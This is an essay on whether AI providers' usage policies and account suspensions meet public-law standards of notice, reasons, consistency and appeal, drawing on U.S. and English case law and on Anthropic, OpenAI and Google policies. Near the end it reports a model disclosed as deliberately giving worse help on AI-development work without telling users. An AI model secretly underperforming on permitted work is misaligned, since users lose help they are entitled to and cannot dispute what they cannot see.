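# Procedural legitimacy of private AI usage policies and risk classifications

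## Private AI rules and the standards of administrative law

A usage policy, or acceptable-use policy, is the set of rules an AI provider publishes to limit what people may do with its model or service. The rules forbid some tasks, attach conditions to others and reserve certain capabilities for users who have shown who they are or what they are working on. The provider writes the rules, monitors for breaches, decides who has committed one and imposes the penalty. Administrative law, which governs how public authorities make decisions, would require a government agency with the same powers to announce its rules in advance, give reasons, treat like cases alike and have someone else review disputed decisions. Private companies have none of these duties by default. Whether they should meet these standards anyway, and how far they could, is a question of procedural legitimacy, which is the acceptability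 of a decision based on how it was made rather than what was decided.

### How a usage policy binds people

Operators of public computers, websites and social media used acceptable use policies long before AI developers did, as Klyman points out in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a survey of 30 AI developers. A policy is not binding on its own, so developers write it into the terms of service that customers accept or, where people can download the model, into its licence.

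Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover its Claude chatbot, are a contract that includes the company's usage policy, and a person agrees to all of it by using the service. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT, likewise make compliance with the company's usage policies a condition of access. OpenAI's *Education terms* contain the legal phrase "incorporated by reference", which means that the policies are part of the contract even though its text does not reprint them.

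The rules also apply to people who never dealt with the provider. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including end users of other firms' products that use Claude. Someone who types a question into a shop's chatbot may be subject to Anthropic's rules but have a contract only with the shop. The policy's latest version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

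If Anthropic suspects a breach, it may warn the user, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, are vaguer and mention loss of access or "other penalties". The conditions for these enforcement actions are loose. Anthropic may cut a consumer off without notice if it believes they have breached the terms. OpenAI may do so if it determines that they have breached its terms or that their use could cause risk or harm to anyone. Neither company has to prove the breach to an outsider first, though both accept appeals.

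Anthropic gives no refund to a subscriber it terminates for a violation, but if it ends a subscription bought on its website for any other reason, it refunds the unused part. A subscriber wrongly terminated for a violation is therefore worse off than one terminated for no stated cause. Suing would also offer little remedy, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts both cap the company's liability, as far as the law allows, at $100 or the customer's recent payments, whichever is greater. Anthropic counts the last six months of payments, and OpenAI counts the last twelve.

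A usage policy is distinct from the model's own refusals. Klyman separates rules about what users do from a "model behavior policy", which concerns what the model does. Many developers, for example, train their models to be polite without forbidding users to write rude text. Anthropic similarly says that being blocked by its automatic filters does not by itself mean that a user has violated anything. A user can also break the policy without triggering a refusal, for example by generating a harmless-looking paragraph and sending it out as mass spam. Enforcement can have more serious consequences than a refusal, because the user can lose the account and everything they have built on it, not just one answer.

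Unlike a usage policy, a provider's internal safety framework sets rules for the company, so a customer cannot breach it or lose an account under it. It covers how staff test a new model and what safeguards they put in place before releasing it. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes work of this kind, including tests for deception and evaluations by outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. The framework overlaps in subject with the usage policy, since staff also test whether a model would help with frauds that the policy forbids.

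### Four standards from public law

The American versions of the four standards come partly from the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which requires fair procedure before the state takes something from a person, and partly from how courts review agencies' work.

Notice means telling people the rules before they apply, and telling an affected person that the authority has made a decision. The first kind was at issue when the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, changed its policy so that even a fleeting expletive could count as indecent. In 2009, according to MTSU's encyclopedia of the First Amendment, the Supreme Court found that the change was not arbitrary. Three years later, in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*, the Court ruled for the networks because the Commission could not apply the new policy to programmes that aired before it had given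 them fair notice.

The leading case on reasons is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), which held that a court can uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave when it made the order. Managers of a utility holding company had bought preferred shares in it while the Commission, the federal regulator of securities markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission found no fraud or concealment, but it approved a plan that required the managers to surrender those shares at cost plus 4 per cent interest, while the other preferred shareholders received stock in the new company. The Commission said the courts already forbade such purchases by people in a position of trust, which was incorrect. Before the Supreme Court, its lawyers offered a better argument, based on the Commission's special experience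 of how managers can steer a reorganisation. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, refused to uphold the order on that basis because the Commission had not relied on it at the time.

Frankfurter explained that, as a practical matter, judges cannot review a decision unless they know the considerations behind it. The rule applies only to agencies. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, a Yale Law Journal article, contrasts it with the treatment of legislatures and lower courts, whose acts judges often uphold on grounds the original decision-makers never stated.

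How much the rule achieves is open to doubt. In his 1943 dissent, Justice Hugo Black complained that the Court was merely sending the agency away to use more words. The outcome gave his complaint some support. When the case came back in 1947, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the Commission had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and upheld the order. Still, the Commission had to adopt the second set of reasons as its own and defend them, which gave the managers more than they had the first time.

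Consistency means treating like cases alike and explaining departures from earlier practice. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court restated that an agency may change its policy if it gives a reasoned explanation, shows that it knows it is changing position, and considers the interests of people who seriously relied on the old policy. Makers of flavoured e-cigarettes had accused the Food and Drug Administration of changing its requirements after they had applied for approval. A lower court agreed and called the change a "surprise switch", as FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Vape Ban Hits the Right Note* reports. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, finding the FDA's refusals of their applications close enough to its earlier guidance. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025),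 Justice Samuel Alito limited the doctrine so that a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion does not count as serious reliance, which leaves little help for people who have merely got used to lax enforcement.

The model for appeals is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City had stopped Juan DeJesus's welfare payments because he refused counselling for drug addiction, though he maintained that he did not use drugs. After he and others sued, the city adopted a procedure for ending aid. If a caseworker recommended it and a supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file. The Court had no complaint about the letter but rejected the review, because recipients could not appear before the official who made the final decision or question the witnesses against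 them. It also required an impartial decision-maker. An official who had worked on parts of the case earlier might still qualify, but not one who had taken part in the determination under review.

These procedural requirements vary with the circumstances. The justices in *Goldberg* weighed what the individual stood to lose against the government's interest in acting quickly. They required a hearing before welfare benefits were cut off because recipients might have nothing to live on while they waited. They contrasted this with cases in which officials may act at once and hold the hearing later, such as the seizure of food unfit to eat. Black dissented here too, objecting that the state would have to keep paying people it owed nothing. Public-law debates therefore addressed speed, cost and the danger of leaving a bad actor in place long before AI companies raised these concerns.

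### Why the standards do not bind companies

*Goldberg* applied because the state was ending the payments. American courts use the state-action doctrine to decide whether a constitutional duty applies to a nominally private body, and the modern authority is *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck (2019)*. New York City had designated a private non-profit, Manhattan Neighborhood Network, to run the public access channels on the local cable system. Two producers made a film attacking the network, which aired it and later suspended them from its services and facilities. They lost their suit under the First Amendment, which forbids the government to discriminate against speakers for their views.

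The U.S. Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, asked whether the private body performs a function "traditionally exclusively reserved to the State". Very few functions qualify, as the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* notes, and running these channels did not, since private operators had long done it too. Justia's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) lists other factors that do not by themselves make a private body a state actor: a licence, contract or monopoly from the government, extensive regulation, or providing a forum for other people's speech.

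A suspended AI user is in much the same position as the two producers but has a weaker case. The city had at least chosen the network for the job, whereas no government appointed OpenAI or Anthropic to answer the public's questions, and answering them was never a task that only governments performed. Showing that a provider sells to the government or that regulators watch it closely would not be enough either. A constitutional claim would need more, such as proof that officials dictated the suspension.

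Under private law, by contrast, a business is generally free to choose its customers. There are exceptions, such as laws against racial discrimination, but the providers' contracts are built on this freedom. Anthropic reserves the right to end a paid subscription at any time for any reason. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access wherever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Legislatures can limit this freedom by statute, as the European Union has done for online intermediaries in its Digital Services Act (DSA). Companies can also limit it by promising their customers a procedure and following it.

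### Two senses of legitimacy

A claim that a private rule system is legitimate can be factual, meaning that the people subject to it accept its authority and mostly go along with decisions they dislike. Surveys, complaints and the number of people who leave are evidence about whether they do. It can also be a claim about what is right, meaning that the authority deserves to be accepted whether or not anyone accepts it. Surveys cannot settle this second claim, because it depends on arguments about consent, fairness and the proper use of power.

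How far users accept a provider's enforcement system can differ from how far it deserves acceptance. Suppose that a provider sends every banned user a courteous, well-written letter and the users do not object, but the classifier behind the bans is wrong half the time. Those users accept a system that does not merit it. Now suppose that a provider reviews every case with care, but nobody believes it, perhaps because of an old scandal. That system deserves more trust than it gets. Notice, reasons, consistency and appeal can make a system both more accepted and more deserving of acceptance, which is partly why companies and critics alike favor them. They also call for caution, since a procedure that makes people feel fairly treated may do nothing to correct mistakes. A user who clicks through the terms has accepted them in a legal sense, but it takes a further argument to show that clicking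 on terms the user could not negotiate justifies whatever the company later does under them.

### The Santa Clara Principles

Social media companies faced these problems before AI providers did. In 2018, a small group of academics, lawyers and activists wrote the Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation, the first widely used attempt to set public-law standards for those companies.

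Under "Numbers", companies should publish, ideally every quarter, how many posts and accounts they flag, remove or suspend, broken down by the rule violated and the source of the flag. Under "Notice", companies should tell affected users which specific clause they broke, how the company detected the breach and how to appeal, in a form that users can still read after losing their accounts. Under "Appeal", a person who had no part in the first decision should review the case, and the user should be able to submit new information and receive an understandable explanation of the result. The drafters added that independent external review might become important in the long term.

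The drafters clearly borrowed from public law. The appeal heading repeats *Goldberg*'s rule about who may review a decision, and reasons accompany both the original decision and the result of the appeal. The drafters followed public law less closely on consistency, which has no heading of its own. Instead, they included statistics, which no single user in a dispute would need but which let outsiders look for patterns across thousands of cases. These totals are a weak check on consistency because they can show that a company suspended more accounts under one rule than another, but not whether two people who did the same thing were treated the same way.

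Companies signed up quickly, and by 2019 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had secured endorsements from twelve, including Apple, Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. According to the report on the organisers' 2020–2021 consultation, only Reddit implemented the principles in full, and the three largest platforms fell well short. Endorsement required nothing further of the companies, and the organisers had no means of enforcing it.

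That consultation drew nearly thirty detailed submissions from about eighteen countries. The revised principles of 2021 are broader and cover every enforcement action against a user's content or account, including pushing a post down the rankings. New foundational principles require companies to run their moderation systems fairly and to provide due process from the first decision onwards, whereas the original text concentrated on what happens after that decision. Commenters pressed hardest for cultural competence, meaning that whoever judges a post should understand its language and context. The drafters left out recommendation and autocomplete systems, which act too often and in too many contexts for case-by-case duties to work.

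They were writing about posts on platforms, but the 2021 wording would also cover an AI provider that throttles or suspends an account for breaking its rules. When Stanford researchers examined ten leading AI developers in 2023, Klyman reports, all ten published what their models could and could not be used for. But only three disclosed how they enforced those rules, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

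## Should private AI rules meet public standards?

The Santa Clara Principles assume that a company with power over people's accounts owes them something like the fairness a public authority owes. Legal scholars have defended that assumption, mostly with social media in mind. They argue that these companies should face some of the restraints that apply to government because they in effect govern their users, who depend on them and find it hard to leave. Some of these premises fit AI providers better than others.

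### Governing in effect

Klonick (2018), in *The New Governors*, used interviews and internal documents to study how Facebook, YouTube and Twitter moderated what people posted. The companies had detailed rules, revised them regularly and trained staff to apply them. Governments, journalists and advocacy groups pressed for changes and sometimes got them. Lawyers had compared platforms to broadcasters, newspaper editors and company towns, but Klonick thought these comparisons missed most of what the platforms did and that "governance" described it better. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had already called the company "more like a government than a traditional company".

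The description applies easily to AI providers, but Klonick's reason for caring about it applies less well because it concerned public debate. In 2016, a live video of the aftermath of the police shooting of Philando Castile vanished from Facebook mid-stream. It came back a few hours later with a warning label, and Facebook blamed a "technical glitch" without giving details. Someone whose chatbot account disappears loses something like a work tool and whatever they stored in it, but no audience, so the case for AI users has to rest more on livelihoods than on democratic participation.

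Even if a company governs, we need a further argument to show that it should govern by public standards. Suzor (2016) argues in *Digital constitutionalism* that the rule of law protects people from arbitrary power, and that they need this protection whoever holds the power. With this in mind, Suzor read the terms of service of fifteen of the largest English-language social media platforms and found that most reserved the right to close an account at any time, for any reason or none. Facebook's terms were the mildest, but they still let the company cut off anyone who broke the "spirit" of its rules or exposed it to legal risk. Suzor observes that terms of service grant power, as constitutions do, but rarely limit it.

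At a minimum, Suzor asks that platforms follow their own rules when they exclude someone, which still lets them write almost any rules they like. Even *Against digital constitutionalism*, which criticizes the wider movement for such limits on private power, grants that the project makes intuitive sense. *Reimagining digital constitutionalism*, which defends the movement, calls it "fundamentally hortatory", meaning that it urges companies and legislators to act but gives suspended users no legal argument to use in court.

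### Dependence and the cost of leaving

According to Klonick, an unhappy platform user can leave, or can try to interest a government, a newspaper or a pressure group. Otherwise they have almost no influence, because the platform earns its money from advertisers. An AI subscriber has slightly more influence, since the provider loses a fee when they cancel, but one fee matters little to a large company.

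How hard it is to switch providers depends on the user. Someone who drafts emails with a chatbot can move to another in an afternoon. A software firm that has spent months adapting its product to one model has to redo and retest much of that work while its customers wait. When only a few providers offer comparable models, some users have no equally good alternative. Switching may not help either if all the providers write similar rules, and Klonick expected platforms' rules to converge.

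So the premise is true of only some accounts. It supports substantial procedural duties towards businesses and professionals who have built on a model, and lighter duties towards casual users as long as they have substitutes. It also supports some protection for people who never chose the provider and can hardly switch from one they have never heard of, such as customers who use a shop's chatbot.

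### Private power in the courts

Judges had to deal with powerful private regulators long before the internet. American constitutional law does little to constrain them because it binds only the state and those who act for it. English courts have occasionally extended judicial review, the procedure for checking whether a public body acted lawfully, to private regulators.

The Court of Appeal's *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987) concerned the panel that polices company takeovers in Britain. City institutions such as banks and insurers chose most of its members. It had no statutory powers and no contract with the firms it regulated, but the Stock Exchange could expel a member whom the panel found in breach of its code. Datafin, which was bidding for a printing company, complained that a rival bidder had breached the code by acting in concert with other parties.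 The panel dismissed the complaint, and Datafin went to court.

The panel's lawyer argued that an unfair panel would lose the City's support, or that Parliament would step in. Sir John Donaldson, the senior judge, replied, "Maybe, but how long would that take", and asked who would help the victims in the meantime. The court held that it could review the panel's decisions, because the government had chosen to rely on the panel and had backed it with statutory penalties. Datafin still lost, since the judges found no ground for interfering with this decision. Donaldson added that courts should normally let the panel's rulings stand during a bid and deal with mistakes afterwards, because thousands of people trade on the assumption that the rulings are valid.

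A later judgment, *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Guinness Plc*, described the panel as part legislator, part court and part disciplinary tribunal. An AI provider also combines those roles. But English courts look for a "public element" in the decision, and *Datafin Redux*, a commentary on the case, concedes that this criterion is "very broad, not to say question-begging". A company that wrote rules for its own product, without any government relying on it to do so, would probably fail the test.

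An AI company would look more like the Jockey Club, which then controlled British horse racing. In 1989, the Aga Khan's filly Aliysa won the Oaks, a major race. The club disqualified her after finding traces of what it took to be camphor, a prohibited substance, in her urine. In *R v Disciplinary Committee of the Jockey Club, ex parte Aga Khan* (1993), the Court of Appeal refused judicial review. Sir Thomas Bingham accepted that the club's powers affected the public and that anyone who wanted to race had no real alternative to its rules. But he found that those powers came from its agreements with owners and trainers, and that the state had never made the club part of a system of government control. Lord Justice Hoffmann said more bluntly that power over a large area of the economy does not by itself bring a private body under public law.

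The Aga Khan had another remedy, though. Hoffmann said that the club's contract with him included an implied duty to conduct disciplinary proceedings fairly. If the club had broken that duty, a court could declare its decision ineffective and stop the club from acting on it. Later cases show the limits of this remedy. The jockey Graham Bradley challenged a disqualification that the club's own appeal board had already cut from eight years to five. In 2004, Mr Justice Richards saw the court's job as checking that the board had stayed within lawful limits, rather than deciding the case again. A decade earlier, the claimant in *Wright v The Jockey Club* had sued for lost earnings. The judge held that a licensing body's implied duty was only to act fairly, so the claimant could not also demand that it take reasonable care.

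Suspended AI users in England could try the same argument. They would find it harder, because a provider's contract may reserve the right to end the service for any reason, and a court will not normally read in a term that contradicts a contract's wording. People who have no contract with the provider are worse off still. Hoffmann recalled a woman whom the Jockey Club had refused a trainer's licence because of her sex. Judges in 1966 thought she arguably had a remedy, but he doubted that it had survived. The shop's customers are in roughly her position. The 2005 decision in *Mullins, Regina (on the Application of) v The Jockey Club* may give them some hope, because the judge said that the High Court can review the lawfulness of discipline by certain bodies with no public function.

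American courts have gone further for people whose livelihoods were at stake. Italo Falcone was a licensed surgeon and obstetrician in New Jersey, with degrees in osteopathy and medicine. His county medical society refused him full membership under a rule that was not in its by-laws. The rule required four years at a medical school recognised by the American Medical Association. Falcone had spent seven months at such a school, in Milan, which gave him credit for his earlier studies. The local hospitals required their doctors to be members of the society, and two of them dropped him.

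In *Falcone v. Middlesex Co. Medical Soc* (1961), a medical society argued before the Supreme Court of New Jersey that a voluntary association may choose its members. The court answered that membership had become "an economic necessity" because the society had a virtual monopoly over the use of local hospitals. The court held that the society therefore had to use its power reasonably, for the good of the profession and the public, and upheld an order to admit Falcone.

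A novelist who loses one chatbot account and opens another elsewhere has no such claim. *Falcone* would matter more where someone's job requires a capability available only through a provider's verification programme. If one company had the only model good enough for some branch of vaccine research, and admitted scientists under a test it had never published, a scientist it turned away would have a complaint very close to Falcone's. It is less clear whether courts would extend a doctrine about professional societies and trade unions to a company selling a product.

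### Contract, competition and speech

The simplest objection to holding private AI rules to public standards is that users agreed to the terms. In the *Aga Khan* case, Lord Justice Farquharson accepted that the Jockey Club offered its rules on a take-it-or-leave-it basis but still thought the consent was real, since nobody has to race horses in Britain. Suzor replies that almost nobody reads standard terms, nobody bargains over them, and people are bad at valuing rights they may need only later.

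That last point also weakens the argument from competition. Before choosing a model, buyers can compare price and quality but not how often each provider suspends people by mistake. Most expect that it will never happen to them, so a provider that spends heavily on careful appeals wins few extra customers. Competition would work better if providers published comparable figures, but that is one of the duties the argument is used to oppose. Procedural duties also restrict companies less than they seem to, because a provider that has to explain a suspension can still forbid whatever it likes.

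In the United States, providers can also invoke their own freedom of speech. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts and required them to tell users why they had removed or altered a post. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court said that choosing and ranking posts for a main feed is expression, much like a newspaper's choice of what to print, and that Texas could not override those choices to get a better balance of views. The Court did not decide whether either law was valid as a whole. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had focused on the best-known feeds and had not considered what else the laws might cover, such as direct messages.

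The duty to give reasons faces a lighter test. Lower courts must ask whether the required explanations would unduly burden expression, and two appeals courts had already disagreed about that. The court in the Florida case thought explaining millions of decisions a day was too much to ask of platforms, while the court in the Texas case thought platforms only needed to expand a complaints process they already ran. Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained* considers the choice of test likely settled, but whether the required explanations pass it remains open.

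Commentators disagree about how far *Moody* reaches. *Speech Nirvanas*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, reads it as protecting platforms' content moderation and threatening many other state laws. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, from a privacy group, concludes that the only activity a majority clearly treated as expressive was removing or demoting content under a platform's own guidelines. If EPIC is right, a provider is probably not expressing anything when it closes the account of someone who used its model for fraud, because it is not arranging other people's speech for an audience. Under either reading, the First Amendment restrains only governments. It may stop a state from requiring providers to give reasons and hear appeals, but it does not stop providers from doing so voluntarily.

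### Abusers, costs and Bagley's warning

Explanations can help wrongdoers evade detection. A fraudster who learns that the provider noticed forty accounts sharing one payment card will use forty cards next time. The provider can usually avoid this by naming the rule and the conduct but not the detection method. Honest users mostly want to know what they are accused of doing, not how the classifier works. In a few cases, even naming the conduct would reveal the method. The best substitute for an explanation may then be a reviewer who sees the whole file but does not share it.

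Review also costs money. Nicholas Bagley, an American law professor, makes a broader complaint about government procedure in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019). He thinks that adding procedure often makes an agency less legitimate, though administrative lawyers tend to assume the opposite. Agencies spend years on hearings, paperwork and lawsuits, which wealthy companies are best able to exploit, and the public loses faith in an agency that cannot get its work done. Similarly, an AI provider's safety team could spend so much time writing letters that it leaves dangerous accounts open.

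This is a good reason to choose procedures carefully, but it applies only partly to AI companies. A government agency that cuts back on procedure can still claim legitimacy because it answers to elected politicians, whereas users cannot vote out a provider's management. Bagley is also criticizing the excess procedure that American agencies have accumulated over decades. A company that closes accounts with a form letter is far from having that problem, and its first few improvements will probably do the most good.

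Bagley's point about who benefits does apply here. Klonick noted that Facebook disclosed in 2015 that it judged Donald Trump's posts by different rules from everyone else's, and that Twitter did the same in 2017. A large business customer can phone its account manager about a mistaken suspension, and it would have a further advantage if appeals required legal argument. A short, free appeal form would mostly help people without an account manager.

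### System-wide failures and bad rules

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Evelyn Douek objects that lawyers picture moderation as a long series of small trials, each with a rule, a judge and an appeal. On a large platform, the most important choices come earlier, when managers decide what a classifier should look for, how many false alarms to tolerate and where to put their staff. An appeal corrects one result without changing those choices. If a provider's classifier mistakes nurses' questions about drug doses for attempts at poisoning, the nurses who appeal get their accounts back, but many others don't appeal, and the classifier keeps flagging nurses. Douek would rather have regulators look at how companies organise enforcement, for instance by requiring companies to separate the staff who apply the rules from the staff who deal with politicians.

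Klonick's reply, which the Harvard Law Review lists as *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, evidently disputes that scholars were so naive. Whoever is right about the scholars, Douek's criticism applies to any provider that treats appeals as enough. But providers still need appeals, because a redesigned classifier does not help the nurse who cannot log in today. Successful appeals are also an easy way to learn that the classifier needs redesigning, provided that someone counts them by rule and type of user and shows the counts to the engineers.

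Procedure can also make bad rules look respectable. *Authoritarian Constitutionalism* (2018), a post on the legal blog Balkinization, responded to Klonick by comparing platforms' rule systems to authoritarian constitutionalism, in which rulers keep to a legal order but the people they rule have no real way to replace them. Facebook's experiment with voting fits the comparison. In 2009, it began letting users vote on changes to its terms, with the result binding if more than 30 per cent of active users took part. Suzor recounts that 668,872 people voted in 2012, and 88 per cent of them opposed the proposed changes, which included ending binding votes. The voters made up less than 1 per cent of all users, so Facebook went ahead with the changes.

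*Democratic legitimacy in global platform governance* holds that democratic legitimacy requires "input" legitimacy, from people having a say in the rules, "throughput" legitimacy, from a fair process, and "output" legitimacy, from good results. Notice, reasons, consistency and appeal mainly improve the process, so a provider could excel at all four while enforcing rules that its users had no say in and that don't benefit them.

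Falcone's experience supports this. He appealed to the state medical society, which gave him a hearing but would not let him bring a lawyer, and then declined to interfere. He appealed again to the American Medical Association, which said it had no jurisdiction. The unwritten rule stood until judges asked whether it was reasonable. Still, the procedure was useful. The county society had said it rejected him because he held a licence in osteopathy and not in medicine, and the court could check that reason and find it wrong. Such errors are harder to find when a company never gives its reasons.

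### Weighing a safeguard

Much of this disagreement is about how much procedure people should get, and when. American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case that arose after the government stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first giving him a hearing in person. The Supreme Court weighed what the individual stood to lose, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the burden the safeguard would place on the government.

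Eldridge lost. Unlike the welfare payments in *Goldberg*, disability benefits were not based on financial need. The evidence came largely from doctors' written reports, and anyone who won a later hearing would receive the missing payments. In dissent, Justice William Brennan noted that the Eldridges had meanwhile lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession.

The Court did not write its test as a formula, but a simplified version looks like this:

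N × (e₀ − e₁) × L > C + D

N is the number of decisions, e₀ is the error rate without the safeguard and e₁ is the rate with it. L is the average loss from one error, C is the cost of the safeguard and D is the harm from the delay it causes. The safeguard is worth adding if the left side, which is the loss it prevents, is greater than the right side.

A hypothetical provider suspends 10,000 accounts a year, 5 per cent of them wrongly. If a trained person reviewed every case, the error rate would fall to 1 per cent, sparing 400 users. A wrongful suspension costs a user $400 on average, so the review would prevent $160,000 of losses. At $8 per case, it would cost $80,000, so its benefit would be twice its cost if the delay did no harm.

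The provider might still decline to pay for it. The $80,000 comes out of the provider's own budget, while the $160,000 benefits users, who could recover little of their loss in court because providers' contracts cap liability. Fair treatment may improve a company's reputation, but this gap between who pays and who benefits is the main reason to doubt that self-interest alone will lead companies to provide enough procedure.

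The inputs are also less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. In *Mathews*, the parties offered reversal rates ranging from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent, depending on which decisions they counted. An average loss of $400 could mean $20 for most people and many thousands for a freelancer in the middle of a job, which would justify a faster process for the freelancer. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, complained in 1976 that the test also leaves out dignity. People want to know why an authority has acted against them even when it was right to do so. That seems a good reason to give almost everyone notice and a short explanation, which cost little, and to use the calculation only for expensive safeguards such as human review.

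The timing of the review can reverse the answer. If the provider reviews each case before suspending anyone, and this keeps every account open for two more days, the inequality still holds only if the delay causes less than $80,000 of harm. That is about $8.40 for each of the 9,500 accounts that did break the rules. Two more days of spam may well do less damage than that. But if the users are trying to build malware or a pathogen, one of them might do $1 million of damage, which would raise the right side of the inequality to $1,080,000 while the left side stayed at $160,000. Any chance above 8 per cent that one of the 9,500 accounts does that much damage is enough to reverse the result.

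In dangerous domains, the provider should therefore suspend first and review immediately afterwards. *Goldberg* allowed this for food unfit to eat, and it resembles Donaldson's advice about takeovers. It removes most of the harm from delay, but innocent users are locked out while they wait. If each of them loses $100 before the reviewer restores the account, the review still saves 400 people $300 each, or $120,000 in total, which exceeds its $80,000 cost. If each loses $200, the review only breaks even, and if they lose any more, it costs the provider more than it saves users.

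## How usage policies sort tasks and users by risk

A provider decides which tasks its rules allow and which people may attempt them before it suspends anyone. These classifications affect more people than suspensions do, because a badly drawn class can shut out a whole occupation, rather than one customer, or leave people without a safeguard they needed.

### Anthropic's classes of task

Anthropic forbids some tasks to everyone and allows others only under conditions. The bans fill 15 sections, from weapons and child abuse to spam, plagiarism and erotic chats. Many depend on circumstances rather than subject matter, such as the bans on probing a computer network for weaknesses without its owner's permission and on tracking people without their consent. So a request that breaches the policy when one person makes it can be routine work for someone else, and the model usually cannot check which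 it is.

The heading over these bans, "Universal Usage Standards", is slightly overstated because Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. The policy does not list those agreements.

High-risk uses are those that can affect someone's health, legal rights, money, livelihood or access to housing, education and essential services. Anthropic lists 11 areas. Three (legal, medical and financial) mainly concern advice. The other eight concern decisions about a person's credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and disputes.

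A letting agent who uses Claude to rank applicants for a flat must have someone with relevant training or experience "meaningfully review" the ranking before acting on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the ranking, remains responsible for the result, and needs a licence if the law requires one for the work. The agent must also tell applicants that AI was involved, but doesn't have to name Claude. Anthropic does not require the agent to explain rejections or offer an appeal.

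The conditions are easy to avoid. Anthropic excludes internal research and summaries from them. If Claude only summarises the applications and a colleague ranks them, nobody has to review the summaries or tell the applicants that AI was used, even though a careless summary could decide who gets the flat. Anthropic also waives human review for certain wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim in full, but not for a partial payment. Public law makes a similar distinction. The hearing in *Goldberg* was for people about to lose their payments, not for those about to receive them.

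The rules fit firms that advise clients better than people asking on their own behalf. The list includes interpreting someone's symptoms to reach a diagnosis. Read literally, this could require a man who asks Claude about his own rash to have a doctor check the answer before he relies on it. Anthropic presumably does not intend that, but the wording does not make this clear.

In 2026, the usage policy for Claude added six kinds of high-risk physical action, for customers who connect Claude to machinery that acts without a person approving each step. The six are moving through places where people may be, applying dangerous force, controlling hazardous energy or materials, acting on the human body, controlling safety systems and running industrial processes. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time. The machine must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses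 its connection to Claude, and something other than the model must enforce limits such as maximum speed or dose. Household devices are exempt if the worst they can cause is discomfort or inconvenience.

Providers can also create classes outside their usage policies. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model, it disclosed in the technical document that it would make the model less effective at helping people develop advanced language models, without telling them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, relays a Wired report that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made the restriction visible. Until then, an affected researcher would have received worse answers without knowing there was anything to dispute.

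### OpenAI's single list and Google's open exception

OpenAI's policy of 20 November 2026 is essentially one list of bans, with no separate high-risk class. It bans automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas "without human review" and gives 12 examples of such areas. Most overlap with Anthropic's, but OpenAI adds critical infrastructure and the safety components of products. A letting agent who used ChatGPT to choose tenants would need a human reviewer, but OpenAI does not specify what the reviewer must know or require the agent to tell applicants about the AI.

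OpenAI's policy handles the case of a man asking about his own rash more neatly. It restricts people who build or offer AI tools that give others tailored advice that requires a licence, so he can ask about himself.

Elsewhere, the two companies disagree. OpenAI bans political campaigning. Anthropic used to ban personalised vote targeting but dropped that rule in November 2026, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, found by comparing the old and new texts. Anthropic forbids erotic chats between its models and adults, while OpenAI's list has no general ban on them. A campaign consultant or a romance novelist can still gain something by switching between the two, although Klonick expected the rules of competing platforms to converge.

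Some users need OpenAI's permission in advance. A website that gives its customers direct access to OpenAI's models needs approval, but a travel app that only uses a model to power its assistant does not. National security and law enforcement customers also need approval. OpenAI may exempt particular partners from some of its bans after considering who they are, what they propose to do, what safeguards apply and what they promise, but it does not specify what standard an applicant must meet on these points.

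OpenAI has used prior approval on a larger scale before. Until October 2022, developers had to wait for the company to approve their applications. It then removed the wait, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register and relied on monitoring instead. Prior approval is slow, but it gives applicants a decision before they build a business that depends on it.

The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy is a short list of bans with a broad exception. Google may allow otherwise forbidden uses for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. This could help users the drafters did not anticipate, such as a historian of propaganda. But there is no form for requesting the exception, so the historian can find out whether it applies only by trying.

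### How automated news left the high-risk list

Until November 2026, Anthropic's high-risk list included automatically generated content published for an outside audience, such as AI-written news. Publishers had to have a human review this content and disclose the use of AI. Rijo reports that the new list omits this category.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gives general reasons for the changes: Claude now does longer and more independent work, the company has seen new kinds of misuse, and customers have given feedback. Anthropic describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. This one is not a clarification, because a publisher who skipped human review would have broken the old policy but does not break the new one.

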